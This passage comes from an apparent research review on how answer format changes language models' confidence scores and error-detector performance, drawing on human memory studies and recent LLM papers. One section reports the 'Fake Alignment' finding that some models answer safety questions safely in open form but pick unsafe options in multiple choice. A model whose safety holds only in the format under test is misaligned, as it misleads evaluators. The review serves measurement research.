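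A comparison of detectors can go wrong in the same way if the model must pick a letter for every multiple-choice question but can say it doesn't know in free-form text. The free-form test will then lack many of the model's worst guesses. In the first experiment, students who could decline to answer left an average of 23.1 of the 60 questions blank in recall and 11.8 in multiple choice. When they later had to fill in the blanks, only 14.4% of the recalled answers and 31.1% of the chosen ones were right. Errors like these should be easy for a detector to catch, so its AUROC could fall when they disappear, even if removing the options didn't make the detector any worse.

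People who answer in their own words can also avoid errors by being vague. A witness who can't remember whether a car was navy or black can say that it was dark. Koriat and Goldsmith prevented this by asking only questions with one-word answers or proper names, and Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) later extended their theory to how people choose the level of detail. A multiple-choice test doesn't let people give a vaguer answer, so it contains no examples of answers that are true because they are vague.

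### How well confidence picks out errors in each format

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students a 60-question test in either recall or multiple-choice format. The students had to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The scale ran from 0 to 100% for recall, but from 20 to 100% for multiple choice, because a blind guess among five options has a 20% chance of being right. The students then took the same test again, but this time they could skip questions and faced either a mild or a severe penalty for errors.

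| | Recall | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers correct | 47% | 64% |
| Average confidence | 50% | 67% |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Resolution (gamma) | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Variance in correctness that confidence explained | 61% | 30% |
| Estimated confidence students required before answering | 66% | 80% |

Calibration was equally good in both formats, and both groups were overconfident by about three percentage points. Resolution was clearly better in recall. If ties are ignored, the two gammas correspond to AUROCs of about 0.94 for recall and 0.84 for choosing.

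The difference came mostly from the bottom of the scale. Both groups used 100% about equally often, but the recall group used its lowest rating 635 times and the multiple-choice group only 273 times. Someone who can't think of an answer to a recall question can be nearly certain that whatever they write is wrong, but someone choosing among five options can't be, because a guess might be right.

Suppose a student knows five answers out of ten, and knows which five. In recall, she is 100% sure of those and 0% sure of the others, and she gets only those five right. In multiple choice, she guesses the other five with 20% confidence and gets one of them right. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated in both formats. But a rule that flags answers below 10% confidence catches all five of her errors in recall and none of her four errors in multiple choice. Raising the cutoff to 50% catches the four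 errors but also flags the lucky guess. Her AUROC is 1 in recall but 0.92 in multiple choice, because she can't tell the lucky guess from the wrong ones.

A confidence measure can work well in both formats and still need to be interpreted differently in each. A 20% rating on a five-option question means the person has no idea which option is right, whereas in recall it means they have an answer in mind but doubt it.

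If confidence is calibrated, cutoffs based on the penalty for errors should carry over between formats better than cutoffs chosen to catch a certain share of errors. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%, whatever the format. When a wrong answer loses ten times as much, as it did under the severe penalty, the cutoff is 10/11, or 91%. The students didn't follow this rule exactly, since they required more confidence in multiple choice than in recall even though the rewards and penalties were the same. They still answered about as many questions in each format because they were more confident in multiple choice.

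In *Recall memory, recognition memory, and the eyewitness confidence-accuracy correlation*, Robinson and Johnson (1996) tested 205 undergraduates on details of a simulated crime. Here too, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy when the questions came without options. Their explanation is that people in a recall test can notice how easily an answer came to mind. Unlike the explanation based on guessing, this one may not carry over to detectors. Lucky guesses limit any detector that can only tell whether the answerer knew the answer, but ease of retrieval is a clue from human memory that a detector may not have.

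Other clues may also change with the format. In *Do Recall and Recognition Lead to Different Retrieval Experiences?*, Uner and Roediger (2022) had people study five-letter words and then showed them no letters, the first two, three or four letters, or the whole word. Accuracy and the experience of recollecting the word both rose steadily with the number of letters, but the feeling of familiarity rose unevenly. If people judged their answers by familiarity alone, the meaning of that feeling would depend on how much of the answer the test revealed.

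People also seem slightly better at spotting their own unrealistic confidence ratings when recalling answers than when choosing them. In *The accuracy of meta-metacognitive judgments*, Buratti and Allwood (2012) asked people 50 questions about a video clip, then let them discard the answers whose ratings they thought were least realistic. This improved calibration slightly in the recall group but not in the recognition group. In a follow-up, *Improved realism of confidence for an episodic memory event*, Buratti and Allwood (2012) had 200 people adjust their ratings instead. Calibration again improved slightly, mainly because people lowered their confidence in wrong answers. All 200 answered recall questions, so the follow-up did not test whether adjusting ratings helps with multiple choice.

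Recall does not guarantee good resolution, however. In their second 1996 experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a recall test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe to be Sydney. Gamma was 0.90 for the ordinary questions and 0.26 for the deceptive ones, and calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. The students still required about the same confidence before answering either kind. The choice of questions can matter more than the format, since the gap in gamma between these two sets of recall questions was more than three times the gap between recall and multiple choice in the first experiment.

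### How the wrong options affect confidence

When people choose between options, their confidence should depend on how plausible the alternatives are. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues (2001) calculated the size of this effect in *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks*. Suppose someone is 80% sure that one statement is true and 40% sure of a second, unrelated one, and then learns that exactly one of them is true. Before learning this, the chance that only the first was true was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that only the second was true was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These are the only two possibilities left, so confidence should become 0.48/0.56 = 86% in the first statement and 14% in the second.

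They then tested what people actually do. In one experiment, 78 students updated confidence ratings that the researchers had made up. In another, 100 students rated 60 real statements (for example, that Jonathan Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels*) and rated them again in pairs of one true and one false. The students gave the competing statement too little weight. McKenzie and colleagues measured this with a weight w, which is 1 for someone who updates correctly and 0 for someone who ignores the alternative:

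odds of A against B = (odds of A alone) / (odds of B alone)^w

For students who could give any two numbers, the best-fitting w was 0.54 in the first experiment and 0.55 in the second. With a w of 0.55, ratings of 80% and 40% would become 83% and 24%, which add up to more than 100%. Among students who were told to make their numbers add up to 100, a simple averaging rule was the best fit for more people. That rule gives 70% and 30%, so confidence in the more likely statement falls when it should rise. No single conversion between the formats therefore works for everyone, even though both formats supply the answers in advance.

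Hanczakowski, Butowska and colleagues (2021), in *The dissociations of confidence from accuracy in forced-choice recognition judgments*, found cases where changing the wrong option affected accuracy but not confidence. Participants studied pairs of words and later chose the right pair out of two. In one comparison, with 32 people, the right answer was always a pair they had studied. Accuracy was 73% when the wrong answer combined words from different studied pairs and 84% when it consisted of two new words. Average confidence in correct answers was 85% in the first case and 84% in the second.

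In an earlier experiment with 40 students, which varied the right answer as well, accuracy fell from 81% on the easier test to 72% on the harder one, while confidence in correct answers rose from 75% to 78%. Within each test, higher confidence still went with higher accuracy, so confidence could help to rank the answers on either test, but it was misleading about which test the students had done better on.

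Hanczakowski and colleagues conclude that people judge the evidence for the option they chose and mostly ignore the evidence for the one they rejected. This fits the low weights that McKenzie and colleagues found, but the view is still disputed. Horry and Brewer had found in 2016 that when people pick a previously seen face from a set, they are less accurate and less confident if the wrong faces look more like it. This is what we would expect if people weigh the options against each other. Hanczakowski and colleagues reply that those faces also looked more like one another, which may reduce confidence on its own.

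If they are right, calibration on a multiple-choice test depends partly on which wrong answers the test writer chose. The same confidence ratings could look overconfident when the wrong options are tempting and well calibrated when they are silly, so we could learn little from those ratings about calibration on a question with no options.

### Limits of the parallel with language models

These experiments come closer to a detector's task than the exam studies, because gamma compares right and wrong answers from the same person. But when Koriat and Goldsmith compared the two formats, they gave each one to different students, so the results can't show whether the same person would doubt the same answers in both. The participants were also mostly undergraduates answering short factual questions, so the experiments didn't cover long replies.

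Some of the findings should apply to models more directly than others. The effect of lucky guesses is arithmetic, so it applies to any model that guesses. Ease of retrieval may have no counterpart in a model, or quite a different one, such as how consistently the model gives the same answer. People neglect the rejected option, but a similar neglect in a model needn't affect a detector that reads the probabilities of the answer letters, because those must add up to 1 across the options. It could still affect a confidence rating that the model writes in words.

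Whether people decline to answer depends on what an error costs them, as the shekel penalties showed. How often a model declines depends on its training and instructions, so two models with the same knowledge could make quite different sets of errors for a detector to find.

The human studies also concern only people's judgments of their own answers. They include nothing comparable to a probe or a separate judge model, so people's advantage in recall is weak evidence about how such detectors will perform on free-form text.

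## What a list of options does to a model's answers

In Koriat and Goldsmith's study, students got more questions right when they chose from five options than when they had to recall the answer. Options often help language models too, but the effect varies widely. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, with and without options on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

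| Benchmark | Correct with options | Correct without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) | 58.8% | 41.7% |
| BBQ-Age (questions that invite stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 47.8% | 91.6% |

The arithmetic result probably arose because the model had to name an option immediately in the multiple-choice version, whereas in free form it could write out its working. Even so, if someone tested a detector on the multiple-choice arithmetic answers, most of the errors in the test would be ones the model doesn't make when it answers freely.

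### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. About 10 of the 40 guesses will be right, so about one in seven of its 70 correct answers is a lucky guess.

Now suppose a detector perfectly separates the answers the model knows from its guesses, giving each known answer a score of 0 and each guess a score of 1. Pairing each of the 30 wrong answers with each of the 70 right ones makes 2,100 pairs. In 1,800 of them, the right answer is one the model knew, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. In the other 300, both answers are guesses and the scores are tied. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is (1,800 + 150) / 2,100, or 0.93, compared with 1 without the options.

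More generally, if the model knows a share k of the answers and each question has m options, then

share of right answers that are lucky: L = (1 − k) / (1 − k + mk)

AUROC = 1 − L/2

| Share of answers known | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 on true/false questions might be poor, or it might perfectly detect when a weak model is guessing. These limits on AUROC don't apply to a judge model that can answer the questions correctly itself, because it can tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

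### Elimination and working backwards

Models can often do better than guess at random. If the model in the example can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions it doesn't know, it will get about 20 of them right, whereas without the options it would still get all 40 wrong. The grader then marks 80 answers correct, a quarter of them lucky guesses, and the same detector's AUROC falls to 0.88.

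In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. They merged the 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asked models to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should score as well as before, but one that relied on ruling out three weak alternatives now has many more to rule out. They call the loss in accuracy the elimination credit. On the reading benchmark QuALITY, it ranged from 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model they tested, to 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

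Blind guessing can't explain a loss as large as 0.24. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.70 on the ordinary questions, the same as the model in the first example. If it had known 60% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 0.62 with 20 options, but it scored 0.47. The longer list doesn't explain the loss either, because when Eltahir and colleagues filled the list with right answers to questions about other passages, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary questions. Some of the loss may come from distraction, though, since an option written for a neighbouring question can mislead a model that would otherwise have chosen correctly.

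Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models with and without options, and corrected for lucky guesses. With k options, they calculate the extra accuracy as

E = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free) / k]

The bracket is the expected score of a model that answers freely when it can and guesses otherwise. A model with 60% accuracy in free form should get 70% with four options, so if it gets 90%, the options have added 20 points beyond what guessing explains. Raman and colleagues report gaps of 30 to 40 percentage points, before correcting for guessing, for models above roughly 50 billion parameters. After the correction, nearly every model still did better with options. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, generally gained the most.

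A model can be right with options and wrong without them because it works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option. This explained only about 23% of such cases for a reasoning model. When models had to reason before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of free-form performance. This suggests that most of the inflation in multiple-choice scores comes from reasoning about the options themselves.

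A list of options helps a model even when the wrong options are carefully written. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC stories. They wrote wrong options that would be hard to eliminate, such as slightly wrong figures and misattributed statements. When the options were removed, the chatbots lost 16–17% of their accuracy on average, and the best ones lost 11–13%.

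Options can hide mistakes in the answer key. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared choosing an option with writing a program that computes the answer. An audit found faults in 19 of the 67 question templates. Dropping these raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for computed answers but by only 2 to 6 points for chosen ones, because models often picked the option in the key even when the key was wrong. A detector validated on such items would be tested against wrong answers labeled as right.

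### Clues in the wording

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this, then tested it on items that were not in its training data.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

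MMLU-Pro is meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four. But a language model wrote the additional wrong options, and they seem to be easier to spot. One model got 23% on MMLU-Pro before it was trained to exploit the wording of the options. Its results after training show how much the wording reveals to that model, and other models may use it less.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and read the reasoning the models wrote. All 12 did better than guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a school science benchmark. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong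 in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked.

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw, because models often infer the question from the options and answer it. When a model guessed at the missing question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of correct answers and 9% of incorrect ones. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding bad test items, therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models solve it from the options and fail to infer the question.

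This defence works better for tests of ability than for tests of detectors. Inferring a question from its options may well take skill, but a user who asks a free-form question supplies no options. A detector trained on multiple-choice items could also learn how correct options tend to be worded.

### Distraction by wrong options

Options can also make a model do worse. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, built a text version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning. Each item is a three-by-three grid of character strings with the last one missing. The strings follow rules, such as getting longer along each row. Models either chose from eight options or wrote their own string, which a program accepted if it obeyed the rules. The wrong options were altered copies of the right answer.

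| | Eight options | Own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.560 | 0.385 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.690 | 0.555 |
| People (9) | 0.430 | 0.444 |

Each model answered the same 200 items once in each format. If we treat the two runs as independent, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. Claude's and Grok's scores fell by more than that, but GPT-5's did not rise by more than that. The researchers turned off reasoning for Claude and Grok and left it on for GPT-5, so the scores may have moved in opposite directions more because of reasoning than because of the models. The human average barely moved, but some people did better with options and others without. Nine people answering 15 items in each format are too few to rule out a difference of 10 points.

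Other evidence suggests that reasoning makes distraction worse. Haznitrama and colleagues found that turning reasoning off improved scores on the multiple-choice matrices but had mixed effects when models wrote their own answers. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) removed the options from a test about what characters in a story believe. Reasoning models improved substantially, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. With the options present, reasoning models often stopped working through the story and tried to justify one of the options.

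This is hard to reconcile with Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models gain the most from options. The type of question may explain the difference. Someone solving an equation can substitute each option and see which one works, but in a story about nested beliefs, checking an option takes as much work as finding the answer. I doubt anyone validating a detector can use one fixed correction for format on both types of question.

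The number of options also affects a model's answers. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelt Korean sentence in a long list. Models confused similar sentences, and when uncertain they tended to pick options near the top. This tendency produces errors that have no counterpart in free-form text.

### When activations point to a different option

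Park and colleagues found that a model may choose a wrong option even though its activations seem to contain the right one. They trained a probe to predict the correct option from the activations and compared its accuracy with the model's. On TruthfulQA, the probe's accuracy was 80.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and the model's was 58.8%. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B was almost as large. On tests of knowledge such as MMLU's science questions, the gap was close to zero.

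The probe learned from labelled questions in the same benchmark, so it could also have learned what right options look like. Its accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the models know the truth about popular misconceptions and fail to say it. Raman and colleagues cite Turner and Kurzeja (2025), who showed that a simple decision tree gets almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the question, about as well as the probe does. The bias benchmarks have a similar problem. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", and a probe can learn to favour that option.

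Park and colleagues also ran a small test without options. They adjusted Qwen's activations as it wrote, using directions fitted on multiple-choice questions. Free-form accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on BBQ-Age, and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The small gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence, from one model, that some of what the probes detected does not depend on the options.

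### Recognising an answer the model can't produce

A model can be much better at recognizing a correct answer than at recalling it. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. For papers with at most two citations, all three had error rates above 98%. But when GPT-4o had to choose between the real author list and three others from the same field, it scored 79% on these papers after correction for guessing. Assuming the usual correction, it chose correctly about 84% of the time.

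A model could choose the right list of names without remembering who wrote the paper, because the names might suit the paper's topic or country. Zhong and colleagues tried two harder sets of wrong options. Swapping just one author in each list barely changed the scores. Substituting a real collaborator of the first author lowered the scores, but they stayed far above chance. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model has stored much of the authorship information but can't retrieve it.

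For these papers, about 16% of the answers on a multiple-choice test would be wrong, compared with almost all of the answers on a free-form test. Errors in the free-form answers could be easier or harder to detect. A model that can recognise the real authors might also be able to identify its own list as wrong, which would help a detector that prompts the model to check its answer. But a detector that measures whether the model has any memory of the paper could accept a fabricated list as correct. Zhong and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

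### Vague, partial and withheld answers

An author list can also be partly right. When GPT-4o named at least one author correctly, it still missed the first author in 41.7% of cases and the tenth in 70.5%. Multiple choice reduces this to right or wrong. To label free-form answers, someone has to decide how many missing names make an answer an error, and that decision changes the labels a detector has to predict. Vague answers, such as "a team at Stanford", raise the same problem.

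Whether a model withholds an answer also depends on the format. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to two of every five questions and told models that they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87–100% of these impossible questions. When they used ordinary multiple choice and listed "none of these" as an option, every model answered fewer of the impossible questions. Qwen3-8B's rate, for example, fell from 99.8% to 45.7%. But ten of the eleven models also became more likely to reject questions that did have a right answer.

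These false answers are errors a detector should catch, and adding one option to the list removes about half of them for Qwen3-8B. Free-form questions have no such option, so the share of answers a model withholds in one format is weak evidence of the share it withholds in the other.

### Checking answers without options

In answer matching, a method from Chandak and colleagues, a second model compares each reply with a reference answer. This works much better than having the model judge replies without a reference. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek v3's agreement with rule-based grading was 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. On science and general exam questions, the best models used for matching agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

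Agreement between multiple-choice and free-form results on these problems was low. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them, and in the other 15% the reverse was true. Some disagreement would occur even if the model answered twice in the same format, so the options don't cause all of it.

Changing the format also changed the models' rankings. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably when models had to answer without options, while several of OpenAI's GPT models rose. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across models.

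However, Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, because many made no sense without their options or had several right answers. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and engineering. A detector study that relies on answer matching therefore covers the free-form questions that most resemble exam questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or by listing several answers.

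### Safe answers and unsafe choices

The format of a question can affect a model's apparent values as well as its apparent knowledge. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, wrote open questions about fairness, privacy, legality and other safety topics, and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with safe and unsafe options. All 14 models they tested gave safe answers to at least 85% of the open questions, but some did far worse on the multiple-choice versions: Baichuan2-13B fell from 100% to 45%, and MOSS-SFT from 95% to 11%. GPT-3.5-Turbo barely changed, from 100% to 96%.

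The models could handle multiple choice in general, averaging 76% on 100 science questions with options and 82% without. Wang and colleagues concluded that some models had memorised the style of a safe reply without learning what makes it safe. To test this, they trained two of the weakest models on the safe answers. Both then scored 100% in the open format, but on multiple choice one improved by only 12 points and the other got 4 points worse.

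The scoring may exaggerate the gap. A model passed a safety question only if it still chose correctly when the options were swapped, so a model that always picked the first option would fail every time, whatever it had learned about safety. The two formats also test different things, since declining to write something harmful is not the same as judging which of two texts is better. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) later found that some of the 14 models tested behaved less safely in forced-choice questions than in open ones, which supports the broader point that safety depends on format.

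## Confidence scores read from a model's output

Removing the answer options changes which questions a model gets wrong. It also changes what a detector can measure, especially if the detector takes its score directly from the model's output. Such scores are popular because they need no training on labelled answers, but some can be computed only when the model chooses from a list of answers.

### From one letter to a whole answer

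A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. To score a multiple-choice answer, a researcher reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer begins and rescales them to add up to 1:

confidence in B = p(B) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

The letter with the largest share is the model's answer, and its share is the confidence score. (A detector's score for error is one minus this.) *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on when models should decline to answer, contrasts this with free response, where the uncertainty is spread over a whole sequence of tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

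p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Because this product shrinks with every token, researchers often apply length normalisation, which takes the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of 0.41 and a normalised score of 0.74. Only the first token was uncertain, and the two predictable tokens after it raise the mean and partly hide that uncertainty.

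Neither version deals with paraphrase. Suppose a model is 80% sure that Washington was the first American president, but spreads that belief over three phrasings. Counting each word as one token, the scores are:

| Phrasing | Probability | Length-normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| George Washington | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| It was George Washington | 0.1 | 0.56 |

Suppose the same model gives a 60% probability to "Ti" as the chemical symbol for tin. The correct symbol is Sn, but "Ti" has only one phrasing. With lettered options, Washington scores 0.8 and Ti scores 0.6. Without them, "Washington" drops to 0.5 while "Ti" stays at 0.6, so the detector ranks the wrong answer above the right one. Length normalisation doesn't fix this, and it gives the highest score to the least likely phrasing. Because some answers have many phrasings and others have one, paraphrase distorts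 the ranking as well as the calibration. If every answer lost the same share of its probability, the ranking would stay the same and one adjustment could restore the calibration.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several confidence scores on exam questions in seven languages. When the questions came with answer options, the probability of the chosen option's letter was the best calibrated score, with a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 across 23 open models. They then removed the options for a few mid-sized chat models and used the average probability of the answer's tokens, which had an ECE of 0.537. They attributed the high error to the score measuring how fluent the text is. Some of the error may also come from the questions, since Chandak and colleagues found that many exam questions make no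 sense without their options.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A prompt can ask the model for both an answer and the probability that it is correct, so the detector doesn't have to calculate a score from token probabilities. This works for multiple-choice and free-form answers, but the stated percentages are often poor estimates. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the scores compared. The models tended to give multiples of five. They also sometimes gave their chosen answer out of four a probability below 25%, which is incoherent because the most probable of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

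Models can also express doubt in words. To turn phrases like "I guess" into numbers, Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language to mark the lowest and highest probability each phrase suggested. They then scored new phrases by how similar they were to the marked ones. When questions had no answer options, the scores from these phrases had an ECE of 0.490, slightly better than the token probabilities but still very inaccurate.

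The best way to ask a model for a confidence score may depend on the question format. *CritiCal* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. In tests of five models, asking about uncertainty gave better calibration on open-ended questions, while asking about confidence worked better on multiple choice. A prompt tuned on multiple choice could therefore work less well on free-form text.

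Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models an answer and had them write only the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the standard reference answer got 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed spelling, which was less usual but also correct. Across all questions, a correct reference answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer, and the two got the same number in 46% of pairs. When the correct answers to the trivia questions used the less usual spelling, they got slightly less confidence than the wrong answers.

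### Turning an open answer into a true/false question

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried to extend the good calibration found with lettered options to free-form answers. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated letter probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. They stressed that the options had to be shown to the model first, because otherwise paraphrases of the same answer would split the probability between them.

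They suspected that this was too easy, because the model only had to compare a few concrete options. To see whether it could judge each option independently, they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. The model chose the new option too rarely, even with 20 examples in the prompt. This matters for free-form answers because all the candidates a model considers may be wrong.

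They instead let the model answer freely, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score, which they called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the option letter for "true". Because the score comes from a constrained question, it is not lowered when the model spreads probability across different phrasings of the same free-form answer.

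The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on true/false questions about answers that people had written, apart from some overconfidence near the extremes. On the model's own answers, P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts also helped on short answers, but helped less on computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems.

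Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that chat models were more confident in an answer when it was written as their own than when the same answer was attributed to the user. P(True) may therefore look better when validated on exam options than it will be on the model's own answers, which a monitor has to check. Recent work often still tests only multiple-choice answers. For example, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested self-verification only on two multiple-choice benchmarks and warns against assuming the same results for open-ended generation.

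Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, and called the resulting score P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they generated 30 free-form answers. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown" to the training data, so that the model would learn a probability of two-thirds.

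The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well but did worse on programming (AUROC 0.687) and school maths problems (0.624). Adding arithmetic, programming and word prediction to the training raised the AUROC on the maths problems to 0.752, but the probabilities for those problems went from mostly too low to too high. All of these tasks were free-form, so a change of subject alone can harm calibration.

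### Agreement among repeated answers

Another way to handle paraphrase is to ask the question many times and measure how often the replies agree. In multiple choice, the score is the share of replies that give the most common letter. In free-form text, another language model first groups the replies by meaning, so that "Washington" and "It was George Washington" count as the same answer. In the earlier example, about 80 of 100 replies would fall into the Washington group, which restores the confidence of 0.8. Of the scores that don't require answer options, this one comes closest to replacing the letter probability, but it needs many replies and a model that groups them correctly.

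*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when this score should be calibrated. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for each question in a set, but that meaning is correct for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of those answers would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training should already have removed the error. But training can only do this if the model can work out how likely each meaning is before it starts writing.

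The theory predicts that base models, which are trained only to predict text, will be well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. It makes no such prediction for models that were trained further as assistants, or for models that reason step by step before answering, since the latter may be unable to predict where their reasoning will lead. Consistent with the theory, only base models giving direct answers were reliably calibrated in tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most people use assistants, so few monitors will run on the base models to which the good results mainly apply.

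Small samples also inflate the score. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one appears 6.2 times in ten replies on average, so the average score is 0.62 when it should be 0.5. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* corrects for this by choosing the most common answer from half of the replies and measuring its frequency in the other half. With 50 replies per question, this lowered ECE for every model and benchmark tested, but never by more than 0.02.

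### The same answer after a different prompt

The probability of an answer string also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang measured this effect in 20 combinations of five open chat models and four question sets. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalised token score after different prompts.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of the token score | Average token score |
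| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.149 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess, and "Answer:" | 0.722 | 0.562 |
| The question with a request for a short guess and its probability, and "Guess:" | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which was higher than the token score's after the bare question and lower after the full request. The token score's AUROC rose from the bare question to the full request in all 20 combinations, so the change of prompt must have changed how the score ranked the answers. The AUROC also rose for larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but results for base models were mixed.

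Most of this change does not show in the ECE figures. The token score's average ECE was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the full request. But the average score was below accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the full request, so the score went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

Most of the gain in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess, plausibly because it rules out most paraphrases, so less of the probability is divided among them. Kim and Kang don't attribute the effect to any single part of the prompt, however. The scores in the last row are also high partly because the model had generated the answers from the prompt in that row, picking the most probable token at each step. With that prompt, they scored 0.187 higher than answers the same model had given to the short-guess instruction, but after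 the bare question the two sets scored almost the same.

Kim and Kang repeated the comparison with lettered options on two of the question sets. The difference in AUROC between stated confidence and the token score shifted by only 0.043 on average between prompts, compared with 0.189 in free form, and the better of the two scores never changed. This comparison overstates how much more stable the letter probability is, because even the plainer of the two multiple-choice prompts told the model to give only a letter. In free form, starting from the prompt that asked only for a short guess, the shift was 0.050, about the same as with options. Much of the apparent advantage of lettered options may therefore come from telling the model exactly how to answer.

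Letter probabilities can also become less calibrated when the prompt changes. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the ECE comparison shifted by 0.343 on multiple-choice science questions. Terranova and colleagues found that the average ECE of letter probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a verbal hedge.

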